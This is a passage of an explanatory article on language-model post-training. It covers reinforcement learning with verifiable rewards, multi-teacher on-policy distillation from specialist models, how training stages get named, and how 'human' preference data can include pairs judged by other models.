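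Tülu 3 used about a million preference pairs but only about 10,000 prompts for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). R1's training relied mainly on automatic checks, and preference-based rewards helped refine the model at the end.

The newest widespread change is multi-teacher on-policy distillation (MOPD), which Xiaomi introduced with MiMo-V2-Flash in January 2026. Developers first train separate specialist models in areas such as mathematics and coding, usually with supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. A single student model then generates its own responses and learns to match the relevant specialist's probabilities at each token. Kimi K3 used nine specialists, and DeepSeek V4 and Nemotron 3 Ultra each used more than ten. Lambert and Timbers attribute the change partly to the difficulty of training one model on everything at once, because gains in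 one area eventually reduce performance in another.

MOPD doesn't fit neatly under either supervised learning or reinforcement learning. The teacher shows what to write next, as in supervised learning, but the student produces the examples, which change as it improves. It is like giving Barto and Dietterich's learner driver an instructor who can say what to do after two wheels have left the road. Some developers combine specialists without MOPD. For MAI-Thinking-1, Microsoft used supervised fine-tuning on the specialists' outputs, followed by more reinforcement learning.

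Training stages are named after different aspects of training. "DPO" refers to the loss, "RLVR" to the source of the reward, and GLM-5's "reasoning RL", "agentic RL" and "general RL" to abilities. Lambert and Timbers describe Llama 3 as having "No online RL", although Meta repeatedly collected human comparisons of its latest models' outputs and trained reward models on those comparisons. Meta therefore used RLHF in the broad sense, but not in the sense that requires PPO.

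The word "human" can be misleading too. Karouzos and colleagues report that the preference data for Olmo 3's Instruct version included pairs judged by GPT models.
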